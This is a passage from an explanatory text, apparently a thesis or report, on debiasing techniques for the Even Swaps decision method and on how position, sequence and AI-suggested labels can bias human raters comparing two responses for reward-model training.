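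- **A rotating reference point.** Some trades start from A and others from B, so neither flat always gets the losses.
- **A restart.** Once the buyer has eliminated some flats, the swaps begin again with the original descriptions of those that remain.

The researchers tested the techniques on a program that simulated loss aversion, a measuring stick bias and random errors. Jenytin's earlier student project, *Simulaatiotutkimus kognitiivisten vinoumien vaikutuksen vähentämisestä Even Swaps –menetelmässä* (2016), ran 2,500 random problems for each combination of problem size, weights, biases and errors. A method that eliminated one criterion after another was never the best. Adding an imaginary reference option improved on it in 76% of the combinations, and a technique from Lahtinen and Hämäläinen's 2016 article did so in 98%.

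The simulated decision makers had exactly the biases that the techniques were meant to cancel. Jenytin warns that real decision makers may have other biases, and that they may answer less reliably if they must use an unfamiliar measuring stick. Reversing a bias also requires knowing its direction, which is harder with raters because nobody has listed the criteria they use.

### What can influence a rater who compares two texts

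A rater who picks the better of two texts doesn't adjust a number, so the simplest form of anchoring can't occur. But the text they read first, any pair they have just judged, and any label an AI system suggests could still influence their choice.

**The response shown first.** Some people favor a position regardless of what is in it, like the Danish travelers who simply picked the option on the left in their first question. A developer can add a position effect b to the Bradley–Terry formula:

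P(first response chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(first) − r(second) + b)))

With b = 0.2, a rater chooses the first of two equally good responses 55% of the time. If the order was randomized and recorded, roughly 800 judgments are enough to detect an effect of this size, so a developer can look for it in existing data.

The first text may also affect what the rater looks for. If it ends with a list of sources, the rater may start to expect sources and mark down a second text that has none. Chapman and Johnson's explanation would predict this kind of influence.

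After a rater sees a very poor pair of answers, the next two may look better than they are. This hardly changes the comparison between those two, because both benefit. However, the previous pair could still change which criteria the rater applies. A rater who has just caught a factual error may check the next pair more carefully for errors and pay less attention to clarity.

These effects have been measured mainly in people who label single texts. They include the sequence effects that Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found and the drift in Beck's hate speech task. Labels in Beck's task also differed significantly depending on whether annotators answered both questions about a statement on one screen or on two. The layout of the questions alone can therefore change people's judgments, but this result doesn't show how much it would change a choice between two texts.

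A suggested label is a direct anchor. Beck tested this in an experiment where annotators checked labels that the researchers presented as the work of an AI system. Annotators were less likely to correct a label if reporting an error also required them to supply the right value. Some apparent trust in the machine may therefore be reluctance to do extra work, which a developer can reduce by making corrections as easy as approvals. Annotators who said they were more skeptical of AI judged the labels more accurately.

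Following a suggestion can also be reasonable, since a good one contains information. Suppose raters working alone choose the better answer 85% of the time, and an AI system's suggestion is right 90% of the time. If raters accept 98% of the correct suggestions and overrule half of the wrong ones, their accuracy rises to 93%. But almost three quarters of the remaining errors are now wrong suggestions that raters accepted. If the system favors long answers, these errors all will too, and hiring more raters who see the same suggestions won't cancel them out.

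Leaving out the anchor worked for rent, and it is the simplest precaution. The rater can choose first and see the suggestion afterwards. A developer could also make some suggestions wrong on purpose to find out how strongly they influence raters.

### What random order can and can't correct

Randomizing which response comes first keeps either response from getting the position advantage every time. A developer who instead always showed the newer model's answer first would credit that model with any advantage of the position. But even with randomization, position still affects individual judgments. Suppose b is 1, a strong effect, and one answer is better by one point. Raters choose the better answer 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, or 69% on average. Without the position effect, they would choose it 73% of the time. A reward model that ignores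 position would estimate the difference as 0.8 points instead of 1. With b = 0.2, the distortion is negligible.

Randomizing the order of answers doesn't remove an effect that depends on what an answer contains. Suppose two answers are equally good, and only one has a list of sources. If that answer comes first, the rater starts to expect sources and chooses it 60% of the time. If it comes second, the rater has already settled on other criteria and chooses it 50% of the time. When each order is equally likely, the answer with sources wins 55% of the time. A suggested label causes the same problem, because it favors the same answer in either position.

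Randomizing the order of the pairs has similar limits. It spreads the effect of a drift like the one in Beck's task evenly across items, but annotators will still label a smaller share of statements hateful overall than in a shorter session.

With active query selection, a developer can still randomize the positions of the two responses in each pair, but not the full order of the pairs, because each pair depends on the answers before it. In the earlier halving example, a single mistake sent all the later questions to the wrong part of the range. Raters who occasionally misread a question will err in different directions, so pooling their answers helps. But if everyone starts with the same pair and it influences them all in the same way, their later questions will be off in the same direction, and pooling won't correct the error.

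Anchoring is a greater danger for an interactive method that questions one person than for a large rating project. Developers of a rating project usually select a whole batch of pairs at once, so they can randomize the order and divide the batch among many raters, although earlier answers still determine which pairs are in it. They can also borrow the idea of several starting points by giving different raters different first pairs.

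To detect a change between batches, researchers could include the same small set of randomly chosen pairs in each batch and give them to new raters. If the answers to these pairs change, the selected pairs around them may be influencing the raters, or the raters may differ between batches. Assigning raters to batches at random would help distinguish these explanations.
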